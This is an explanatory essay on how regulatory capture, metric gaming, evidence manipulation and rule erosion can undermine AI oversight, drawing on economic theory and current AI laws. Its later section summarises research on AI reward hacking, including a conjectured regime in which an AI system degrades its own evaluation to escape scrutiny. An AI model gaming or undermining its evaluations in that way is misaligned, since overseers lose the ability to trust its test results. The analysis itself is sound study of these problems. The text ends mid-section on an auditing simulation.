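# How incentives can undermine AI governance: regulatory capture, manipulated evidence, eroding rules and bargained rights

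## Who oversees AI, and who gains when oversight is weak

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, public institutions and company rules that shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on oversight, in which someone other than a system's builders checks what the system can do, what harm it could cause and whether its maker has followed the rules. Oversight costs companies money, slows them down and occasionally forces them to give up a product. Companies therefore have a constant incentive to seek checks that are light or slanted in their favour, and politicians and rival governments sometimes have their own reasons to want the same. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in older industries for half a century. It is more acute in AI because a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about the most advanced systems,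 and the institutions that oversee them are only a few years old.

### The overseers

Legislatures write binding rules and regulators apply them. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and software that infers emotions at work or in school. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, carry the strictest duties, which were postponed and now begin in December 2027. A third tier requires only disclosure. Chatbot providers, for example, must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the last tier, minimal risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

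General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the EU AI Act. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that status once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. According to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), the provider itself must evaluate such a model, attack it in tests to find weaknesses, and assess the risks, so the supervised company produces the first evidence about its own product.

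The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to source code if necessary), and require changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market. Fines run to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. National authorities police most other AI systems and have been slow to organise. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business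 outlet Yicai that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

In the United States, the states have moved first. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments in a report with each new model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.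 Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if they see an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; the governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it also creates a dedicated oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. No federal statute overrides these laws, but the White House has tried to override state AI rules by other means, beginning with an executive order in December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No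 President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Other bodies with less formal power work alongside the regulators. Government AI institutes test models and develop testing methods, usually without authority to punish anyone. Christoph mentions an international network for this work whose members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Standards bodies turn broad legal duties into technical requirements. For example, a law may demand an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a committee then decides which test counts. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, providers of general-purpose models may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is an official European technical standard. Much of what the AI Act means in practice therefore comes from documents that no parliament votes on.

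A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI system or reviews a company's safety claims. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use such evaluators and to disclose how much they involved them with each model, but it sets no minimum. The last form of oversight is the companies' own frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangers a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. SB 53 gives these frameworks legal force but lets each company choose most of their content, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

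### Where the pressure comes from

The oldest explanation for weak oversight is that the costs of a rule fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread across many people. Suppose a testing rule would cost each of five companies $100 million a year and spare each of 100 million people an expected loss of $20. The rule is worth having, since the public gains $2 billion and the companies lose $500 million. But each company has $100 million at stake and can justify a permanent team of lawyers, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $20.

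The imbalance extends to economic estimates, because the people whom weaker state rules would harm rarely have an economist on staff to produce their own. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue that the group's chief economist expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the total rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The group's underlying complaint is reasonable, since complying with many different laws is expensive and, by the same analysis, states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 alone.

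Overseers also depend on the companies they oversee. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that the expertise needed to govern the most advanced AI sits almost entirely inside the regulated companies, along with the data and the models themselves. Higher private pay makes it hard for regulators to hire specialists, and a small team has to take more of what a company tells it on trust. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across two units, one for the most advanced models and one for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended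 at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Career hopes can also influence officials, more subtly, through the revolving door, the movement of staff between overseers and the companies they oversee. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, or may learn the field well and regulate strictly to become worth hiring. Von Knebel cites research supporting both effects and warns that banning officials from later industry jobs could deter good candidates from joining the regulator.

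Competition between companies can directly weaken safety. A developer that delays a release for another month of testing bears the whole cost of the delay and loses customers to its rivals. Each developer may therefore test less, even though all of them might prefer that everyone test more. Competition can also make a company want rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may wish to write their existing practices into law. Doing so costs these companies little and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

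Opponents of regulation can use rivalry between states as an argument. Companies regularly told policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race" with China, according to one of the experts. The worry may be sincere, and for some rules it may be justified. But almost any rule slows somebody down, so the same argument can be made against good rules as well as bad ones.

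Pressure can come from politicians too. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

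### Four threats in one invented case

These pressures can damage oversight in four ways. The first is *regulatory capture*, in which the regulated industry's influence on those who make or enforce the rules leads to policy that goes against the public interest. The second is the manipulation of metrics and evidence. *Metric gaming* improves a score without improving what the score should measure, while *evidence manipulation* means withholding, selecting, timing or shaping evidence so that overseers reach a conclusion that suits the supplier. The third is *rule erosion*, in which many small changes, exceptions, delays or lapses in enforcement weaken the protection a rule provides. The fourth is *rights rationalisation*, which presents the loss of a right as a necessary trade-off without showing that the loss is necessary or proportionate.

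A hypothetical country lets private software screen claims for disability benefit. The law requires each system to have a risk score, which is the share of valid claims it rejects in a test. No system may score above 2%. Anyone whose claim the software rejects has the right to have a caseworker review the file.

The regulator owns no test files, so the vendor supplies them and picks ones with complete medical records. The software wrongly rejects 1.5% of valid claims in those files, so it passes. But one in five real claimants has gaps in their records, and for them the error rate is 12%. The true rate is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.6%, nearly twice the limit. Choosing the files this way is evidence manipulation. It would have been metric gaming if the vendor had instead tuned the software to the test files, lowering the measured error rate without reducing errors elsewhere.

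Officials come to rely on the vendor's score for its software, which arrives on time, costs the agency nothing and fits into the annual report. The two employees who used to pull files at random move to other work, and after a few years nobody at the agency knows how the software performs on files that the vendor did not choose. This is *information capture*, meaning influence gained by controlling what overseers know through the selection, framing or volume of information.

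Next the vendor releases a cheaper version that scores 2.7% on the same files. Its lobbyists argue that the 2% limit was always arbitrary, that a neighbouring country allows 3%, and that a delay would leave thousands of people waiting for money. The regulator raises the limit to 3% for one year, then renews the change, then exempts pilot projects altogether. These small steps, each made for a stated reason, add up to rule erosion. The new version wrongly rejects 15% of files with gaps, so its true rate of wrongful rejection is about 5.2%. Out of a million valid claims a year, the software rejects about 52,000, while the legislature had meant to tolerate 20,000.

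Caseworkers now receive more requests for review than they can handle, and the ministry abolishes the right to a review on the vendor's advice. It tells the people who lost their benefit that everyone else can be paid quickly only if there are no reviews. That may be true, but nobody has compared the alternatives, such as sending the fifth of files that are incomplete straight to a caseworker. Until somebody does, the ministry's argument is rights rationalisation.

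By this point the case also involves regulatory capture, although nobody took a bribe and several officials acted in good faith. It could have been avoided with modest effort. If the regulator had checked a few hundred randomly chosen files in the first year, it would probably have found the problem before anyone had reason to defend the score.

### Influence and capture

Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers produced it through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying, job offers or control of information. If the ministry in the invented case had raised the limit on its own initiative to save money, the result would have been a policy failure but not capture. If the vendor had shown that human caseworkers wrongly reject 8% of valid claims, and that the 2% limit was keeping better software out,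 a higher limit would have resulted from industry influence but benefited the public, so it would not have been capture either. In the Utah case, the letter from the White House was political pressure, but calling the bill's defeat capture would require evidence that industry influence lay behind it and that the public lost by it.

This definition is wider than the popular one. In economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies seek strict rules because they keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also count successful lobbying for weak rules or none at all. Von Knebel uses a distinction from the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which leaves it with rules significantly worse than it could have had. Weakly captured rules are usually worth repairing, but strongly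 captured ones may be worth abolishing.

Regulators need information that companies have, so excluding companies would not solve the problem. The former congressional staffer in the study by Wei and colleagues described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that served the exchange. A legislator without independent expertise cannot easily separate the two.

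California's law shows how hard it is to tell, even afterwards, whether an industry has captured its regulation. In early 2024 one expert worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation. According to the text reproduced in AGORA, the legislature found in 2025 that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It then made the frameworks mandatory. This could equally be an industry writing its own rules or a legislature taking a practice that worked and requiring the remaining companies to follow it. To decide between these readings, we would need to know whether the legislature would otherwise have passed something better.

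A charge of regulatory capture needs proof of a bad outcome and proof of what caused it, and one kind of evidence rarely supplies both. A lobbying register can prove that a meeting took place but seldom what it changed. An experiment can isolate a cause among volunteers, but real inspectors may behave differently. An interview can reveal private conduct, but only through one person's memory and opinions. Most information about industry influence is private, which is one reason Wei and colleagues relied on anonymous interviews. In California, developers' incident reports and their summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. People also disagree about what the public interest is. Across 17 interviews, the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

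## Theory: why a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. Many economists at the time still assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although nearly every later discussion of capture starts from his article. Later models differ from Stigler's on how capture happens, and therefore on what would prevent it.

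### Regulation as a purchase

A government can force people to act against their wishes, which no company can do. According to Stigler, an industry can use this power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes (butter producers want less margarine on sale) or fix prices. Subsidies attract newcomers, who then claim a share. Stigler's example is the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. When he wrote, for instance, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

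Voters put up with this partly for the reason Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a group benefits from successful lobbying whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each would rather leave the work to others, especially in large groups. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler concluded from Olson that compact groups of producers would beat consumers. He added that citizens cannot vote on oil quotas separately from everything else. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined opponents, and the voters who gain seldom notice.

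Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trains carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also predicted that large, urban professions would obtain licensing laws earlier than others. Of 22 estimates across 11 professions, nine were statistically significant. The direction of all nine matched his prediction, but he admitted that the results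 were not robust.

This is weak support for a claim about regulation in general, and a later assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, holds a more moderate view. He accepts that a rule can benefit the public on balance and still favour big companies, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large manufacturer can afford this more easily than a small one. American banking rules introduced in 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost also led many small banks to close.

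### Paying an official to stay quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) shows how a company could capture an agency even if the legislature cares about the public and has the power to abolish the agency. In the paper's model, the company knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds proof, but the legislature knows only what the agency reports. A low-cost company would like to pass for a high-cost one, because the government would then pay it too much and it could keep the difference. An official who finds proof of low costs can hand it over or claim to have found nothing, but cannot forge evidence.

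Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the company. It will spend up to 100 on favours, but these are worth less to the official than they cost the company. An expensive dinner is worth less than cash, an illegal payment carries risks, and many officials dislike betraying the public. If each unit the company spends is worth 0.4 to the official, the official values its best offer at 40. The legislature can keep the official honest by paying a reward of at least 40 for the proof. In the paper's notation, the company must spend 1 + λ to give the official a benefit of 1 (here λ is 1.5), so the reward must be at least the company's stake divided by 1 + λ.

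Laffont and Tirole include the risk of punishment in λ. To make the effect of penalties easier to see, we count them separately in the table, which uses invented numbers.

| Situation | Sum | Smallest reward that keeps the official honest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| The official has a 10% chance of being caught and losing 150 | 40 − 15 | 25 |
| Instead, the company has a 10% chance of a fine of 300 | 0.4 × (100 − 30) | 28 |
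| The company can offer a legal future job, worth 0.7 per unit spent | 0.7 × 100 | 70 |
| As above, but only honest officials can expect a different job worth 50 | 70 − 50 | 20 |

Future jobs can change the sum in either direction, depending on whether they reward leniency or rigour. A ban on all later industry jobs would remove both effects and bring the reward back to 40, which is worse than the last row. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) gives another reason why a company might prefer jobs to bribes. Hiring is public, so current officials can see that the company rewards leniency, which they couldn't learn from a secret payment. In the paper's model, allowing or forbidding the later job depending on what the official reported is usually more efficient than banning all such jobs.

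The rewards needed to keep officials honest become impractically large at the scale of AI. Suppose that hiding a bad test result would let a company launch a model worth $1 billion to it, and that an official values each dollar the company spends on influencing them at one cent. The reward for honesty would have to be $10 million, which no civil service would pay. Penalties for hiding the result can reduce the reward needed, but only if someone is likely to discover the concealment.

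The legislature in the model can also reduce what the company gains from concealment. It can pay supposedly high-cost companies something closer to a refund of their expenses, so that a low-cost company gains less by pretending to be one of them. If this cuts that gain from 100 to 60, the necessary reward falls from 40 to 24. But high-cost companies then have less reason to become efficient, and prices rise. Guarding against capture can therefore make regulation worse even if no official ever accepts a favour.

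Legislators can reduce what an AI company gains by influencing an official if they make the company's duties depend less on the official's judgement. The EU AI Act does this with its computation threshold for systemic risk, which doesn't require an official to report how capable a model is. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, and an official with more discretion could correct the classification of models that the threshold gets wrong.

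The model also implies that an environmental group and a polluting company can both benefit from keeping the legislature uninformed. Suppose that a factory's pollution rises with its output, and that the legislature sets a lower output when it knows less about the factory's costs. The legislature's ignorance then benefits the environmental group as well as the company that is hiding its costs. If the factory has to stay open, a stronger environmental group can even increase the company's profit. Consumers who want high output gain nothing from concealment, so in this model they have no power over the agency however well they organise. Predicting who will win therefore requires knowing whether each group benefits from concealment as well as how much it is willing to pay, whereas in simpler versions of Stigler's theory willingness to pay is enough.

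These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. One is that the legislature serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call "clearly an oversimplification". The others are that the agency's budget fixes its chance of finding proof, and that the proof is clear once found. These last two fit tests of AI models poorly, because the result often depends on how hard the testers try to bring out a dangerous ability. An official who wants to please a company can simply stop looking, and may not need to hide anything. A large reward for reporting dangerous abilities would encourage officials to search more thoroughly, but also to exaggerate when the evidence is ambiguous.

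### Dependence and overload

A company can capture a regulator without any exchange of favours. In *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017), a regulator can pay for accurate information or use a less accurate version that the company supplies free of charge. The regulator saves money by passing on the company's version, and the company profits from the inaccuracy. Of the theories of capture, this one probably best fits an understaffed AI regulator such as the EU AI Office, which starts from companies' own evaluations of their most powerful models. Lowering the cost of independent tests would help prevent this kind of capture, but punishing bribery would not.

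Too much information can be as damaging to regulation as too little. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how American agencies write rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The law requires an agency to consider everything interested parties submit, and sets no limit on how much they may send. Appeal courts, by comparison, restrict the length of written arguments and even the type size. A company that can afford engineers and lawyers sends letters, technical studies, comments and petitions throughout the process, and can threaten to sue if the agency overlooks a point.

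The volume of material also drives away the company's opponents. A public interest group has to pay somebody to read it all before the group can respond. As the dispute becomes more technical, the group also finds it harder to explain to donors why the rule matters, so it can expect to raise less money, and eventually it drops out. The agency then loses the people who would have pointed out the weak studies and irrelevant details, and most of the remaining threats of legal action come from the company's side.

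Wagner calls this information capture, though the term is sometimes used more broadly to include selective or slanted evidence. It can affect even officials determined to resist industry, and it can happen without any company intending it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the official knows the truth and needs a reason to report it, whereas here the official may never find the truth among the submissions. Demanding more documents from AI companies could therefore make matters worse unless the regulator also limits their length, hires people to read them or pays somebody to argue the other side.

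### Thinking like the industry

Officials can also favour an industry because they have come to share its worldview. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture and suggests three routes. Officials trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. These influences can sway an official even when the other side has better evidence and arguments.

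Kwak draws on laboratory experiments for the first two routes. In one, people gave more money to members of their own group, even though the groups were arbitrary or trivial. In another, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz, and other players then made them better offers in a bargaining game. These games are very different from a bank regulator's work, but Kwak also gives a telling anecdote from 2010. When a team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive mistook an official from the institution's existing regulator for one of the visitors, and the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

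Cultural influence can also work against industry. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment. Before 2010 no American financial regulator had consumer protection as its main task, so few people joined one to protect consumers. In AI, the companies hold most of the expertise, and officials may have the same training and friends as the people whose models they examine, so the theory would predict sympathy for the companies. If an AI institute recruited mostly people who feared the technology, the theory would instead predict a bias towards strict rules.

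The theory of cultural capture is very hard to test. Kwak "completely" conceded this in a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because any regulatory decision has several possible explanations and nobody collects data on officials' social lives. This is a good reason not to accuse a particular agency of cultural capture without other evidence, but a weaker reason to ignore the possibility when designing an agency, because rules against bribery do nothing about deference or friendship.

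### What it takes to prove capture

Because there are so many routes to capture, a critic can explain almost any disappointing decision as capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars do this too. One popular piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, since it would come to take the railways' side. The letter doesn't show whether the regulator did so. Stigler argued that researchers should infer the purpose of a law from its effects. Since every regulation leaves somebody better off, this method will nearly always suggest that a law was meant to serve some group.

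Carpenter and Moss say that a claim of regulatory capture should meet three requirements. First, the accuser should set out what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong. Second, the accuser should show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Third, there should be evidence that the industry intended this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The third requirement rules out cases where a company merely benefits from a regulator's mistake.

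Suppose a committee drafting an AI standard removes a requirement for outside testing after several companies object. The two drafts and the companies' letters would show what changed and what the companies wanted. But anyone alleging capture would still need to argue that outside testing was worth its cost, and to rule out other reasons for the change, such as a shortage of qualified testers.

Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest American example, but even there they question whether anyone has proved that the airlines caused the policy. Kwak has the same difficulty proving that industry influence caused financial deregulation before the crisis of 2007–2009. The results were disastrous, but a reasonable policy can turn out badly, and at the time there were plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Carpenter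 and Moss accept that their test will miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error, partly because critics so often demand the abolition of the agency. The balance between these errors is different for someone designing a new AI regulator, because a precaution such as random testing can be worthwhile even if nobody has proved misconduct.

### Too many rules or too few

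Stigler mainly had in mind regulation that protects established companies from competition. *Cartelization by Regulation* (Laffont and Tirole, 1993) describes how an agency can keep a new company out of a market by manipulating the information the agency produces about the benefits of entry. A rule can also protect established companies without any manipulation. If documentation and testing cost every AI developer $5 million a year, the expense is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

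Dickinson (2026), a law professor, applies the argument to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Lawmakers also have to guess how the technology will develop, so their rules may lock in early designs and discourage experiments. He would rely mostly on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, which courts can apply to new products case by case.

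Industries also gain when rules disappear. Carpenter and Moss distinguish capture that reduces competition from "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the regulation that applies to it. Kwak describes several possible examples in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they held, which allowed them to borrow more. In return it received new oversight powers that it hardly used. AI companies that set their own danger thresholds in frontier safety frameworks have similar freedom. Another US agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, appeared to attract fee-paying banks by promising lax supervision. Any scheme that lets AI companies choose between competing private regulators carries the same risk.

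AI companies have concentrated interests, but that alone does not show which kind of capture to expect. An established developer might welcome a licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford, but oppose a rule that would delay its own next release. California's SB 53 is hard to explain as a barrier to entry, because most of its duties do not apply to smaller developers. Stigler noticed that politics can favour small companies. Under the oil import system, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest. Dickinson's preference for general law also addresses only one kind of capture. It would prevent companies from using AI-specific rules against newcomers, but companies that want no AI-specific rules can lobby for general law too.

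### When the regulator is the danger

Professions threatened by AI, rather than the AI industry itself, could capture a central AI regulator, as the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued. In Stigler's example, railways similarly backed weight limits on trucks, which competed with them. Doctors and lawyers already have professional bodies, money and a respectable reason to object to a chatbot that does part of their work. Some of their objections will be correct, which makes the self-interested ones harder to recognise. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of the regulated industry, but they allow other interest groups to take its place.

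A more basic worry is that the government will misuse the regulator. Dickinson lists biased enforcement among the hidden drawbacks of early legislation. An agency needs powers like those of the EU AI Office to stop a dangerous product, but a government could also use those powers to punish a company whose chatbot criticises it, or to favour a national champion. Merely threatening to use them might be enough to make a company comply, and would leave little evidence.

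Laffont and Tirole's model cannot be used to decide how much power is too much, because it assumes a legislature that wants what the public wants. They also suggest that limiting an agency's scope may be worthwhile when nobody in government is benevolent, which favours narrow powers. Wagner's evidence favours a larger and better-funded agency, since a weak one depends on whatever the industry sends it. A legislature could partly reconcile the two by giving an AI regulator generous funds for independent testing while requiring it to publish its reasons, and defend them in court, before it withdraws a model. The requirement would slow down an official with bad motives, but also one who is trying to stop a dangerous model within days.

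## Theory and simulation: how metrics and reports are gamed

An honest regulator with its own testing budget still has to choose what to measure, and companies will respond to that choice. A company that needs a certain score before it can sell a product will work to reach that score, which sometimes improves the product too. Economic theory helps explain when it doesn't, and a recent simulation shows how a company could file misleading reports for years without failing an audit.

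### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. Policymakers hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply, because the two had moved together in the past. Under Goodhart's law, any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

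The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law for social statistics in the same decade. The more a number matters for decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it describes. Campbell's examples include police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupted only the number. But the target also damaged the justice system itself, because burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed.

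A company can game a test with or without intent, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives an example of each. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included several standard tests in GPT-4's training data, so part of a high score could reflect familiarity with the questions. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

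Neither law predicts how large the distortion will be, and plenty of targets do some good. To say when a target is likely to backfire, we need a model of what people give up to meet it.

### Rewarding what can be measured

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Its first example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents prefer a fixed salary because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't cover.

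In the model, a worker divides attention between several tasks, and the employer can base pay only on what it can measure. The simplest version assumes that an hour of work is equally tiring on any task, so any bonus for the measured task, however small, draws all of the worker's attention to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure the builder's care or helpful advice. If a careless job is worthless, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk.

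The flat fee works on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. If the builder would do nothing without a bonus, the flat fee would buy nothing. The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. When effort on one task makes the other easier, a bonus can improve both. A rule that rewards AI companies for keeping good records of failures might work this way, since the records also help engineers find faults. A rule that rewards an AI model for refusing the dangerous requests on a published list is more likely to draw staff away from dangers not on the list.

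Some business practices fit the theory. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on commission might neglect it. The comparison supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who apply for a manager's job.

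Besides weakening the bonus, an employer can forbid activities that compete for the worker's time, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A regulator could divide the work in the same way by having a third-party evaluator look for dangers that the standard tests miss, for a fee that doesn't depend on what it finds.

### Gaming a test and degrading the evaluator

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems instead of employees. They study reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting gaps in its evaluation without achieving what its designers wanted.

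Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between accuracy, which the test measures, and caution, which it doesn't. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the designers value both equally. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives each a quality of 7.1. If training has left the system's behaviour half driven by the score and half by the designers' real goals, accuracy counts fully and caution only half, so the system spends 80 on accuracy and 20 on caution. Accuracy, and with it the test score, rises by 26% to 8.9, but caution falls to 4.5 and total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4.

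Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the test misses at least one quality and the system responds at least partly to the test. The system then puts too little effort into whatever the test misses, whichever training method the designers use. The proof doesn't show that the loss is large. It is 5% in the example, and would be smaller if accuracy and caution tended to improve together.

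Their second proof concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Each tool needs a check, and each pair of tools may need one too, because one tool's output can be the wrong input for another. If every pair matters, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A developer that can afford five checks per tool covers 91% of the checks needed for 10 tools, but only 10% of those needed for 100. As more tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

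Wang and Huang also claim to prove that the distortion must get worse as coverage falls. This doesn't follow from their model, in which a test that covers almost nothing also diverts very little effort. Extending the example above to many equally important qualities gives a loss of 1.1% with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100, and 0.5% with 1,000. Falling coverage is still a problem for anyone who relies on the test to find faults.

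So far the test itself has stayed the same. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime, and contrast it with a Campbell regime in which the system spends some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. Improving the test helps in the Goodhart regime but may not in the Campbell regime, because a capable system could degrade the test faster than the designers improve it. They conjecture that systems switch to the Campbell regime above some threshold of capability, and that just above the threshold a more capable system may serve its designers worse. Neither conjecture is proved, and both assume that evaluations become less complete, or at least no more complete, as systems become more capable. The argument for a threshold also depends on a mathematical condition that Wang and Huang have not verified in general.

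The distinction is also useful for companies, where it doesn't require a threshold. Volkswagen gamed a fixed test, whereas a company that overwhelms an agency with technical studies, as in Wagner's account of information capture, makes the agency worse at judging anything the company sends.

### Twelve reports and one auditor

A product can change after it has passed its tests, so regulators also ask for regular reports. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates how a company might exploit such monitoring. It draws on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to report on content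 moderation every six months, and on the AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems.

The simulation runs for 12 rounds, equivalent to six years of half-yearly reports. In each round, the company reports a value between 0 and 1, such as the share of complaints that a platform handled correctly, and the number of cases behind that value, either 1,000 or 100. The true value usually starts at 0.5 and moves a little at random each round. The auditor first commits to an audit policy. The company then commits to a reporting strategy, knowing whatever the auditor has disclosed.

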